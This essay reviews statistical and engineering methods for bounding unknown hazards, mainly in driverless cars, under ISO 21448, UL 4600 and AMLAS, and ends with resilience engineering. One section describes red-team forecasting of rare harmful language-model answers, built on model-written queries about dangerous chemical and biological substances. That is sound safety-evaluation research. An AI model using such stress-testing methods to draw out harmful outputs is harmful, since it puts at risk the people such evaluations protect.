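| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

For the imaginary category alone, the rule of three gives about 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 scenarios, and much of the table is close to those figures. The jump in the top row probably comes from categories that the finer sorting left with only one or two members. One member among 9,841 suggests a frequency of about one in 10,000, and being confident of seeing something that rare takes about 30,000 draws. So the same 9,841 scenarios are more than enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure for choosing between 64 and 128 categories.

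The study has deeper problems as evidence about unknown unknowns. The researchers balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of a real motorway. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it would put a wrong-way driver in a familiar category. And a dataset can pass the test while missing any number of categories rarer than the imaginary one, possibly including all of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise.

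In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea of missing mass to situations that a dataset contains too rarely for a model to learn them well. Their measure is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples, which equals the missing mass when τ = 1. They calculated it for 1,674 short recordings from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking and falling, and for 275 hospital admissions. In both cases, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

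The agreement is less striking than it looks, because the figure depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the states. In the hospital data, a state was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. The 95 per cent therefore means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a code shared with at most three other admissions, which is hardly surprising in so small a sample. With another set of sensor recordings, they increased the number of states from 14 to 44 and then 78 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The blind-spot mass rose, although the recordings were the same.

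They present the measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated their results using each state's share of the sample as its probability. A state with no examples then has a probability of zero, so the 95 per cent figure excludes unseen states. The figure is also not a failure rate, because a model can do well in a state with few examples if that state resembles others.

The best reply to the sorting problem is to base types on engineering decisions and to fix the rule before anyone looks at the data. If two surprises count as one type whenever a single repair deals with both, the missing mass estimates how often the car will meet something that needs a new repair. Someone outside the company could do the sorting. Pal and colleagues suggest merging states when there is a physical reason to do so, for instance by correcting for a sensor's orientation so that the model does not have to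 learn each orientation separately.

### How often and how bad

A missing mass of 0.05 per cent could consist of harmless events, such as an ostrich on the verge, or dangerous ones, such as a lorry shedding its load. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 likewise distinguishes the number of hazardous scenarios from the risk, which also depends on their probability and the severity of the harm. The standard requires developers to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no figures for an acceptable number or probability of hazardous scenarios, but suggests 16 methods of evaluating the risk.

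Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences. In their illustration, a backward fall has five times the weight of walking. But people can't assign a weight to a state they haven't thought of.

Engineers can use the deletion argument to get round this, because they can judge how dangerous a singleton was after it has happened. If 2 of the 25 singletons in the invented log were near-crashes, the chance that a randomly deleted event was both new and dangerous is 2/50,000. About 40 in every million future events should then be dangerous and of an unseen type. But two near-crashes are very little data for an estimate, and a type of event that kills many people once in a billion miles will almost certainly not be among the singletons. For the worst harms, it makes more sense to measure the harm directly, without sorting events into types.

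### Starting from a partial belief

Analysts can count deaths without first listing their possible causes, so a fleet that drives far enough without a death provides evidence about unknown hazards as well as known ones, weighted by how often the fleet met each. The difficulty is the number of miles required. Bayesian reasoning can reduce that number by including what engineers knew before the test, but a full Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody knows nearly enough to do that, so analysts often fill in the rest with a mathematically convenient curve.

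Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief from the assessor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, when Waymo had driven a little over 20 million test miles. The assessor might start with 90 per cent confidence that the car's fatality rate is at most 1.09 × 10^−10 per mile, one hundredth of the human rate in 2013. The remaining 10 per cent of the probability could lie anywhere above that rate.

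Infinitely many priors fit this description, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. If nobody dies in the test, this prior puts the whole 90 per cent at the engineering goal, the least safe rate consistent with the belief. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, because a car at that rate is the most likely of all unacceptable cars to complete the test without a death.

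The assessor then updates this prior on the miles driven. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the engineering goal and p for the highest acceptable rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver, the assessor sets this expression to 0.95 and solves for n. The answer is 69 million miles if θ is 0.9 and 476 million if θ is 0.1, compared with RAND's 275 million.

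The saving is less impressive than it looks because, as Littlewood and Strigini warned long ago, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior belief. The assessor who needs only 69 million miles was already 90 per cent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the test raises confidence in a much weaker claim from 90 to 95 per cent. The same formula gives 273 million miles for an assessor who starts at even odds, almost exactly RAND's figure, and no miles at all for one who starts at 95 per cent.

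Zhao and colleagues would reply that separate evidence can support the belief. For example, a car might have a simple safety system, free of machine learning, that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add independent test results, experience with comparable systems, and formal procedures for questioning experts, which nuclear risk assessors have used. They also recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values, which matters because the choice of θ can change the answer sevenfold on the figures above.

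The method does make the assumption explicit, and it is strict in other respects. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates. Deaths also greatly increase the mileage required. In one example with 43 deaths, showing a rate 20 per cent below the human rate requires 79 billion miles, even with θ at 0.9. A conventional uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, requires 6.4 billion.

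### When the road changes

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the log. A log recorded before electric scooters reached a city contains no scooters, and its singletons give no indication that scooters will appear. Engineers can check the forecast during deployment. The forecast from the invented log is about 50 events of unlisted types in the next 100,000, so if 200 occur, either the road or the way events are sorted has probably changed. But this check can detect a change only after the cars have started encountering the new events.

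Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the old miles are enough. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the car must drive about 19 million more miles without a death in the new city, and at 80 per cent it must drive about 170 million. The latter is more than the first city required, because the assessor lacks the strong direct belief about the car's safety that they had in the first city.

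*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) works through a milder change, from winter to summer in the same city. In its numerical example, adverse scenarios fall from 14 per cent of the total to 9 per cent, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. The assessor is also 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

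After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent. Further winter driving adds very little, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how high it can go. The 1,000 winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones.

The ratio of about eight to one is probably optimistic, since going from winter to summer is easier than the reverse. The comparison between seasons also includes only the adverse conditions that somebody thought to list. If summer has its own hazard that nobody has imagined, the 90 per cent figure is too high, and the calculation will not correct it until the car fails.

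### When the records are thin

In a paper also from August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when a log records that software failed but not how. Their example is a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one.

As long as the monitor has never failed, a log that separates these errors supports the same confidence as one that only counts them. After a single failure, the results differ. Suppose the assessor's prior allows that a good monitor practically never makes one of the two errors, and a detailed log then shows that error. On the worst-case reading, the monitor is not a good one, and no further run of successes can restore the assessor's confidence. An assessor with the coarse log cannot tell which error occurred, and calculates that a finite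 run of successes is enough. Even if the assessor has grounds to believe that every monitor makes both errors at some minimum rate, the run required with the detailed log can be about a thousand times longer than with the coarse one.

The method is built to be conservative, but it becomes more optimistic when it has less information, which is uncomfortable. It considers the worst prior for the data it has, but it cannot account for facts missing from the log. Salako and Muhammad address this by calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two errors and using the lowest value.

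They also examined the assumption that each decision by the monitor is independent of the last. If the assessor has any doubt about this, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate and then falls, eventually to zero. This is because even a bad monitor can succeed many times in a row on a long calm stretch of road, so a very long run of successes begins to look like evidence of calm roads. The less the assessor doubts independence, the later the decline begins. Some doubt seems unavoidable for a fleet whose cars all meet the same weather on the same day.

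### How far to drive for one hazardous behaviour

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to shorten the road test that ISO 21448 uses to quantify residual risk. It starts from the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason and could cause a rear-end collision. The car must drive a distance of −ln(α)/A without such an event, where A is the highest acceptable rate of these events and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that exceeds that rate. With α at 5 per cent, this formula gives the rule of three.

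Road testing can bound the risk from unknown causes because the test specifies a hazardous behaviour but not what causes it. If the car brakes, the event counts equally whether the cause was a shadow, a metal drain cover or something nobody has ever thought of. However, each hazardous behaviour needs a separate calculation, so there is no target for a behaviour that is missing from the list, as blocking a fire engine might well be.

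Some of the reduction in test driving comes from working backwards from the harm. If only one false braking in 100 leads to a collision, the car may brake falsely 100 times as often as the acceptable collision rate, and the test is 100 times shorter. Betschinske and colleagues consider this approach ready to use, provided the probabilities in the chain from false braking to collision are right for the car under test. A related approach is to measure a more frequent event earlier in the chain, which takes less driving. For example, the software may wrongly predict many collisions for each time it actually brakes.

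Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest calls and extrapolates it to collisions. Earlier studies that used it on ordinary driving data got results consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the standard test. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. A curve fitted to one kind of near miss is also of little use for estimating the risk of collisions that happen without such near misses, such as a collision with an object that the sensors never detect.

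Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten approaches have substantial gaps and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They are more sceptical than Zhao and colleagues about using prior beliefs. Nobody has a standard way to turn expert knowledge or an earlier model's record into a prior, and a small change in software can greatly alter a car's behaviour. For now they recommend a flat prior, which gives up the reduction in test miles that a stronger prior would allow. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but their rating of this approach seems right for a company assessing its own car. A regulator with access to many companies' records might be able to justify a stronger prior.

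### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have the same problem of scale. They test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test whether a harmful behaviour will appear in a much larger deployment.

Testers of a language model can repeat exactly the same situation, which a road tester cannot do. A query that nearly always draws a refusal may still draw a harmful answer once in many thousands of attempts. Each test query therefore has a probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the model has so far always behaved well. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the most dangerous queries,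 the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The researchers tested the forecasts by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and putting them to Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. Forecasts for the most dangerous query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores. The average error for the most dangerous query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments measured harm by the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence or keyword,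 which is a rough stand-in for usable instructions.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who change their approach after a failed attempt. The researchers also chose the harmful behaviours in advance, but did not know which queries would trigger them. The forecast therefore covers unknown causes of a known harm, much as the braking test does, but not behaviours that no one has thought to measure.

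A developer who gets a worrying forecast about a behaviour will want to see examples of it. The benchmark *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic transcripts in which a model shows a specified rare behaviour, such as profanity or a switch of language. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline that samples from the model until it has some examples and then fine-tunes the model on them. This baseline needs more samples to find its first example when the behaviour is rarer.

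## The view that systematic engineering can turn unknown hazards into known ones

Engineers can use an estimate of the missing mass to judge roughly how often something new will happen, but not what it will be. The people who write and apply safety standards concentrate on identifying these unknown hazards. They think many are unknown mainly because nobody has searched for them well enough. A thorough analysis before release uncovers some, and road tests and monitoring uncover more. Once engineers know about a hazard, they can write a requirement for it and test the car against it in the usual way.

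Rueß and Burton (2022) do not expect the list of hazards ever to be complete. In *Safe AI*, they accept that an open environment will keep producing conditions that no specification covers, and they aim to reduce uncertainty to an acceptable level. Engineers have long tried to make risk as low as reasonably possible, and Rueß and Burton suggest that engineers should also be as certain as reasonably possible.

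### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car-industry standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples below are for a car with automatic emergency braking.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car ahead slows gently, and the system correctly does nothing | Area 2: engineers have found that the system sometimes brakes for a large road sign |
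| Unknown | Area 4: a plastic bag blows across the road, which nobody had considered, and the system correctly ignores it | Area 3: the system would brake for a certain metal drain cover, but nobody has found this out |

Engineers shrink Area 3 by discovering its scenarios, which then move to Area 2. They shrink Area 2 by improving the car until those scenarios are harmless. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), has a separate clause on evaluating each area. The areas describe one version of one car, so a software update can make a harmless scenario hazardous again.

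In its standard, ISO (2022) breaks a hazardous scenario into a chain of causes. A triggering condition, such as an unusual road sign, activates a weakness in the system. The weakness may be a gap in the specification (the developers left that sign out) or a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. The vehicle then behaves hazardously, for instance by braking for no reason. This leads to harm only if someone could be hurt and nobody regains control in time. Engineers can start searching from any link in the chain, so they may find a weakness before they know what would trigger it.

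### One triggering condition from design to release

ISO's example of a triggering condition is a road sign on a motorway that an emergency braking system mistakes for a vehicle ahead. Betschinske and colleagues summarise the standard clause by clause, and this example can illustrate each step.

Engineers start with the vehicle's behaviour, before anyone has thought of signs. Needless braking could cause a rear-end collision or make passengers fall. Engineers keep it in the analysis because a driver following closely may be unable to stop, and the collision may injure people. They could exclude it if each of these hazards were either harmless or generally controllable.

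Next the engineers set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will tolerate. ISO 21448 lets them justify it in several ways, such as by comparing the system with existing ones or by showing that it prevents more harm than it causes. In the standard's example, the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Analysts calculate the human rate from the distance all vehicles drive in a year and the number of such collisions. If drivers in some country covered 600 billion kilometres and had 200,000 rear-end collisions, the average would be one per 3 million kilometres. The engineers can add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

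They then search for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that could trigger them. The annexes to the 2021 draft include guidance on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts take each action the system can perform and ask when performing it, or failing to perform it, would be dangerous. For braking, they soon ask what the sensors might mistake for a vehicle. If someone thinks of large signs just beyond the crest of a hill, where only the upper part is visible, at about the height of a lorry, that scenario moves into Area 2.

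Engineers can respond by improving the system, restricting its use or handing control to the driver. If they require the camera to confirm whatever the radar detects, the car may no longer brake for signs but may brake too late for a lorry in fog. So after each change, they repeat the search for hazards from the beginning.

Once engineers judge that the design needs no further changes to be safe enough, they test it in the scenarios they know about. They test the sensors, planning software and brakes separately, then the whole car, using signs of various sizes in various positions.

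Engineers evaluate the scenarios they do not know about by driving on real roads and watching for needless braking, whatever its cause. If the limit is one event per 3 million kilometres, the rule of three requires about 9 million kilometres without one. A car that brakes for a drain cover after 5 million kilometres fails the test. The engineers cannot make up for the failure by driving further, because that would give an unacceptable system extra chances to pass. They add drain covers to the list of known hazards, modify the system and start again from zero.

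A discovery late in the test is therefore expensive, which gives a developer a reason to explain it away. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of engineers and researchers who foresaw this problem for companies that count miles without a crash. A manufacturer might argue that a particular crash was extremely rare, was someone else's fault, or could not happen with the next version of the software.

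After release, the developer monitors the cars in use and checks, among other things, whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate. ISO added a clause on this in 2022, when it also extended the standard to all levels of driving automation.

The procedure is sensible, but it leaves two large decisions to the developer. One is how thoroughly to search for triggers, since no test shows that a team has thought of enough. The other is how much risk may remain. The seminar found that ISO 21448 still gives no guidance on this, although the standard does explain how to justify a limit.

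Waymo's published methods are similar. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs candidate software through a set of simulated scenarios before starting driverless service in an area, scores collisions and serious injuries, and compares the totals with acceptance criteria. The set can include only scenarios that someone has already identified, so this mainly tests Area 2. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), experts make the final decision by judging the results of several methods, and Waymo delays a launch if the review reveals critical problems.

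Listing a hazard is also only the first step in understanding it. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how sensor noise affects models that turn images and language into driving actions. A single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios. Two kinds of disturbance could cause the same average error in the car's path even though one caused severe failures far more often. The paper therefore recommends a separate noise limit for each scenario and a limit on how often severe failures occur.

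### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required developers to write a safety case built from explicit claims and gave them long lists of topics to consider, called prompts. Koopman and Widen cite one highly recommended prompt, to add up the risks from all hazards. A developer who checks hazards only one at a time may find each risk acceptable and overlook an unacceptable total.

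Prompts are useful against unknown knowns. A team that has never thought about downed power lines or a crossing guard with a lowered stop sign can learn about them from a prompt if another team has already considered them. For a hazard that nobody has encountered, prompts can help only by starting a useful train of thought.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose a developer claims that its cars detect road workers from at least 50 metres away in all but one case in 10,000. Engineers can count how often a car first detects a worker from less than 50 metres away. If this happens once in 500 cases, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone. When the engineers investigate these late detections, they might find a weakness nobody had identified, such as too few people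 in yellow clothing in the training data.

An indicator can thus expose an unknown cause before it does harm. But it works only for claims that somebody has chosen to measure, and only if the developer has another way of knowing that the worker was there, because the car records no late detection if every sensor misses the worker.

Participants in the seminar proposed treating the claims in a strong safety case as a Bayesian prior and updating them with monitoring data. If a company counts only crashes and other failures of the whole vehicle, it can adjust its confidence in the car but can't see which claim was wrong. More detailed monitoring can contradict a particular claim or assumption. Nobody had a settled method for combining correlated measurements, or for combining confidence in many claims into overall confidence.

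### What AMLAS requires of a learned component

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies the same kind of reasoning to a single learned component, such as a pedestrian detector. Its guidance document, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template for part of the safety case, returning to earlier stages when the results require it.

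In one of their examples, a detector must find pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers have to turn this into something they can measure in the model's output, which is a rectangle around each person. They require that no rectangle be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. A model that drew no rectangle around a pedestrian would satisfy this, so engineers also need a requirement for missed pedestrians. Engineers can easily lose part of the original meaning in such a translation, and a model can then pass every test and still be dangerous.

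AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and explicitly assumes that engineers have passed the right ones on to the component. It can reveal that the training data lack pedestrians in snow. But if the vehicle's engineers have overlooked a hazard, the component's safety case will omit it too. The guidance also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it fits a pedestrian detector better than a driving system that learns by trial and error.

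### Current editions

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still in force. ISO's project listing for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* showed a second edition at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The new edition's published scope repeats the 2022 wording and gives no sign of a new approach to unknown hazards. UL 4600 is in its third edition, which extended the standard to autonomous lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

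ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, puts more emphasis on searching for failures. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), the document requires scenario generators that stress-test a vehicle's navigation, and recommends simulation. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another document, ISO/TS 5083, as suggesting that cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much test driving as current driver-assistance systems. They point out that the usual calculation would give an infeasible distance. The draft's suggestion is practical, but it is based on existing practice, and a similar distance is much weaker evidence when the acceptable failure rate is lower.

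### Searching a simulator for failures

If hazards remain unknown partly because people search for them poorly, better search methods should find more of them. In adversarial search, a program chooses the tests that seem most likely to make the system fail, instead of picking tests at random.

The program first has to learn which tests are dangerous, which is difficult if the system almost never fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this at DeepMind by using records of the same system from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The search program then drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the test with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the finished system failed.

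They tried the method on five simulated cars, which failed if they hit a wall, and five simulated human bodies, which failed if they fell over. The table gives the median number of tests before the first failure.

| System | Random testing | Adversarial search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a randomly generated track | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Human body trying to stay standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

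With the human body, a tester using random tests would need about 330,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, which is more than the roughly 300,000 runs used to train the body. Repeating the tests that had caused failures during training took a median of 10,000 tests to find a failure, so most of the gain came from the network's ability to recognise new dangerous conditions.

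The speed-up depends on the finished system failing in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inadequate if the failures look nothing alike. This is a serious limitation for unknown unknowns, because the records will not include a weakness that appears only late in training or that no earlier version encountered.

### From finding failures to measuring their rate

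A search that deliberately picks dangerous tests makes a system look much worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal operation and q(x) its probability in the test. If the tester runs n tests, the estimated failure rate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)] cₜ

where xₜ is the starting condition of test t, and cₜ is 1 if the system fails that test and 0 if it does not. The fraction p/q is the weight of each result.

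Suppose a dangerous kind of junction appears in one in 10,000 of a car's journeys, and a tester includes it in half of 1,000 simulated runs. The tester weights each failure there by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the car fails 50 times, always at such junctions, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000 journeys. With random testing, the tester would need 100,000 runs on average to see one failure.

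Uesato and colleagues show that the most efficient test weights each condition's usual frequency by the square root of its chance of failure. The estimate will be right on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the tester never excludes a condition that can cause failure. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as almost perfectly safe, a short test will probably miss that condition and give an estimate that is too low.

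When failures are extremely rare, a tester can approach them in stages. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) start with ordinary simulated conditions and score how close each run comes to disaster. They use the scores to shift the next set of runs towards danger, estimate how much rarer each set is than the last, and multiply these ratios together to estimate the overall failure probability. The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so if each stage is ten times rarer than the one before, about six are enough to reach a one-in-a-million event. The method needs a simulator that can show which small changes would make a run more dangerous, or a good approximation of such a simulator.

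### What the simulator leaves out

All these methods find failures in a modelled world. Sinha and colleagues state that they assume the model of the operating conditions is given, so every failure they find lies within that model. In the formula for importance sampling, if the simulator has no pedestrians in mirrored costumes, p(x) is zero for every scene that contains one. Such scenes contribute nothing to the estimated failure rate, however many runs the tester adds.

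A search within the model can still find hazards its designers did not expect. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes AI agents that write scenarios in a structured file, which a game engine then runs. The system flags a scenario as Area 3, unknown and unsafe, if the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The label is fair in that nobody knew the vehicle would fail there. But the agents work with a fixed grid of positions and with conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and objects that block the view. They can discover that an arrangement of familiar things is dangerous, as with Koopman's person, pole and stop sign, but they cannot discover things in the world that the simulator lacks.

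Generative world simulators, such as the one Waymo introduced in 2026, make the modelled world much larger. A neural network trained on video produces what the car's sensors would record, so a tester can describe a scene in words instead of waiting for a programmer to build it. An elephant in the road is then as easy to test as a parked van. However, a person or program still has to specify the elephant, and testers will struggle to check whether its simulated laser reflections are realistic if nobody has recorded reflections from a real one. The network also doesn't provide the frequency of elephants on real roads, so p(x) remains unknown, and a tester who finds a failure cannot tell how much it adds to the risk.

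Such a simulator should therefore be better at moving scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2 than at showing that Area 3 is small. To learn what the simulator lacks, developers still need driving on real roads, reports from other companies, or monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs during operation.

### A review of 210 AI safety benchmarks

Developers of language models and other AI systems rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each addresses.

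| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | Fixed prompts that try to draw out a harmful answer |
| Known unknowns | 33 | Automated searches for new ways to cause a familiar harm |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | Problems documented in other research, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | Open-ended tests that can reveal behaviour nobody predicted |

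In one of the two exceptions, researchers had a language model write large numbers of test questions, which uncovered behaviours nobody had been looking for. The other, LLMArena, has several models interact and can reveal group behaviour, such as herding, that does not appear when each model is tested alone. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out.

A count as low as two is to be expected, because a benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models, and a behaviour that has a fixed test is no longer unknown. Teams may also look for new failures in exercises that never become benchmarks, and the review would not count those. The five benchmarks on unknown knowns are stronger evidence that poor searching is part of the problem, because other researchers had already documented those weaknesses and the people who designed safety tests could have read about them.

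### Whether standards define safety too narrowly

Koopman and Widen object that a better search for hazards is not enough if the definition of safety excludes some of what can go wrong. In ISO 26262, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means injury to people. ISO 21448 keeps these definitions of safety and risk. An engineer using these definitions may therefore overlook the blocked fire engines. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares requiring the absence of unreasonable risk to requiring that food be non-toxic, which is a lower standard than edible.

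Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, with a limit on total risk as only one of them. Losses would include injury and damage to property, the environment and society. Risk would cover patterns of losses, so a car that halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths might still be unacceptable. They also remove the phrase that restricts a safety case to a given operating environment, so the developer would have to show what the car does outside the conditions it was designed for.

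Constraints can help with hazards that nobody has foreseen. If the car must leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on, engineers do not have to predict every chain of events that might put the car in a fire crew's way. But somebody still has to think of the constraint, and San Francisco's firefighters supplied this one after the cars had got in their way. A list of constraints can be incomplete in the same way as a list of hazards.

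Practitioners can reasonably defend the existing definition because it describes unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves room for objections about fairness or blocked fire engines. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Waymo argues for keeping the definition because no activity is free of risk, so the public has to agree on an acceptable level, and because no single number can capture the safety of such a complex system. On this view, developers can deal with the new problems without new definitions.

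Koopman and Widen anticipate the argument that engineers could just interpret the old terms more broadly. They reply that a company concerned mainly with compliance will choose whichever interpretation costs least. Their reply is persuasive for companies that treat a standard as a checklist, though such companies could also write themselves a short list of constraints. Koopman played a leading part in writing UL 4600, which he and Widen rate above ISO 21448 for how it handles uncertainty at release.

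Koopman helped to organise the 2024 seminar, which included engineers from Waymo, Bosch and Nvidia. Despite the argument over definitions, its participants agreed that unknown unknowns are unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world, and that an average accident rate is probably not enough to judge those systems by. They suggested that before a release, a developer should ask whether the expected level of safety is acceptable and how uncertain that expectation is. If the uncertainty is large enough to leave a serious chance of unacceptable harm, the developer may need to collect more data first.

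## The view that safety under surprise depends on human adaptability

Resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s, studies how people and organisations cope with hazards that nobody foresaw. Researchers in the field argue that some events will always fall outside what a design allows for, and that safety then depends on people adapting. A pilot or a nurse can drop a plan that no longer fits, call for help, or use equipment in a way its makers never intended. On this view, a company that removes people to prevent their mistakes may also remove a source of safety that nobody has measured.

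### Four meanings of resilience

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, groups the uses of the word "resilience" around four ideas in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015). The examples below are for a hospital emergency department.

| Meaning | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Return to normal after a shock | The department reopens a week after a flood |
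| Robustness | Keep working under disturbances that its designers modelled in advance | A generator starts when the mains power fails |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretch its capacity to adapt when a surprise challenges its limits | After a disaster that no plan foresaw, staff turn a corridor into a ward and call in colleagues |
| Sustained adaptability | Keep adapting through many cycles of change | Decades later, staff still have the time and authority to reorganise |

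Engineers who follow ISO 21448 make a car more robust by finding hazards and designing for them. Robustness does not cover unknown unknowns, because nobody has modelled them, so Woods is mostly interested in graceful extensibility. Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound.

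Brittleness is the opposite of graceful extensibility. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* defines it as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. A brittle system can still be reliable, since it may work perfectly for years if nothing pushes it that far.

Suppose an emergency department has 20 beds and can treat everyone on time whether 8 or 18 of them are full. If a coach crash then brings in ten casualties, the department can cope if 8 beds were full, but not if 18 were, unless its staff can find more room. Woods uses the term "saturation" for the point at which a system has nothing left to respond with, and proposes measuring how close a system is to it. This seems a good measure when the surprise is too much of something familiar. It is less useful when the surprise is of a new kind, because nobody knows which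 capacity to measure.

### How adaptation breaks down

Woods describes three ways in which a normally adaptive system can fail. In the first, decompensation, problems pile up faster than people can respond, until they have no responses left. In the second, groups work at cross-purposes, each pursuing its own goals sensibly but making another group's work harder. A robotaxi that stops suddenly to avoid a crash and blocks a fire engine is a similar case. In the third, an organisation keeps to an outdated approach and explains away the evidence against it. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

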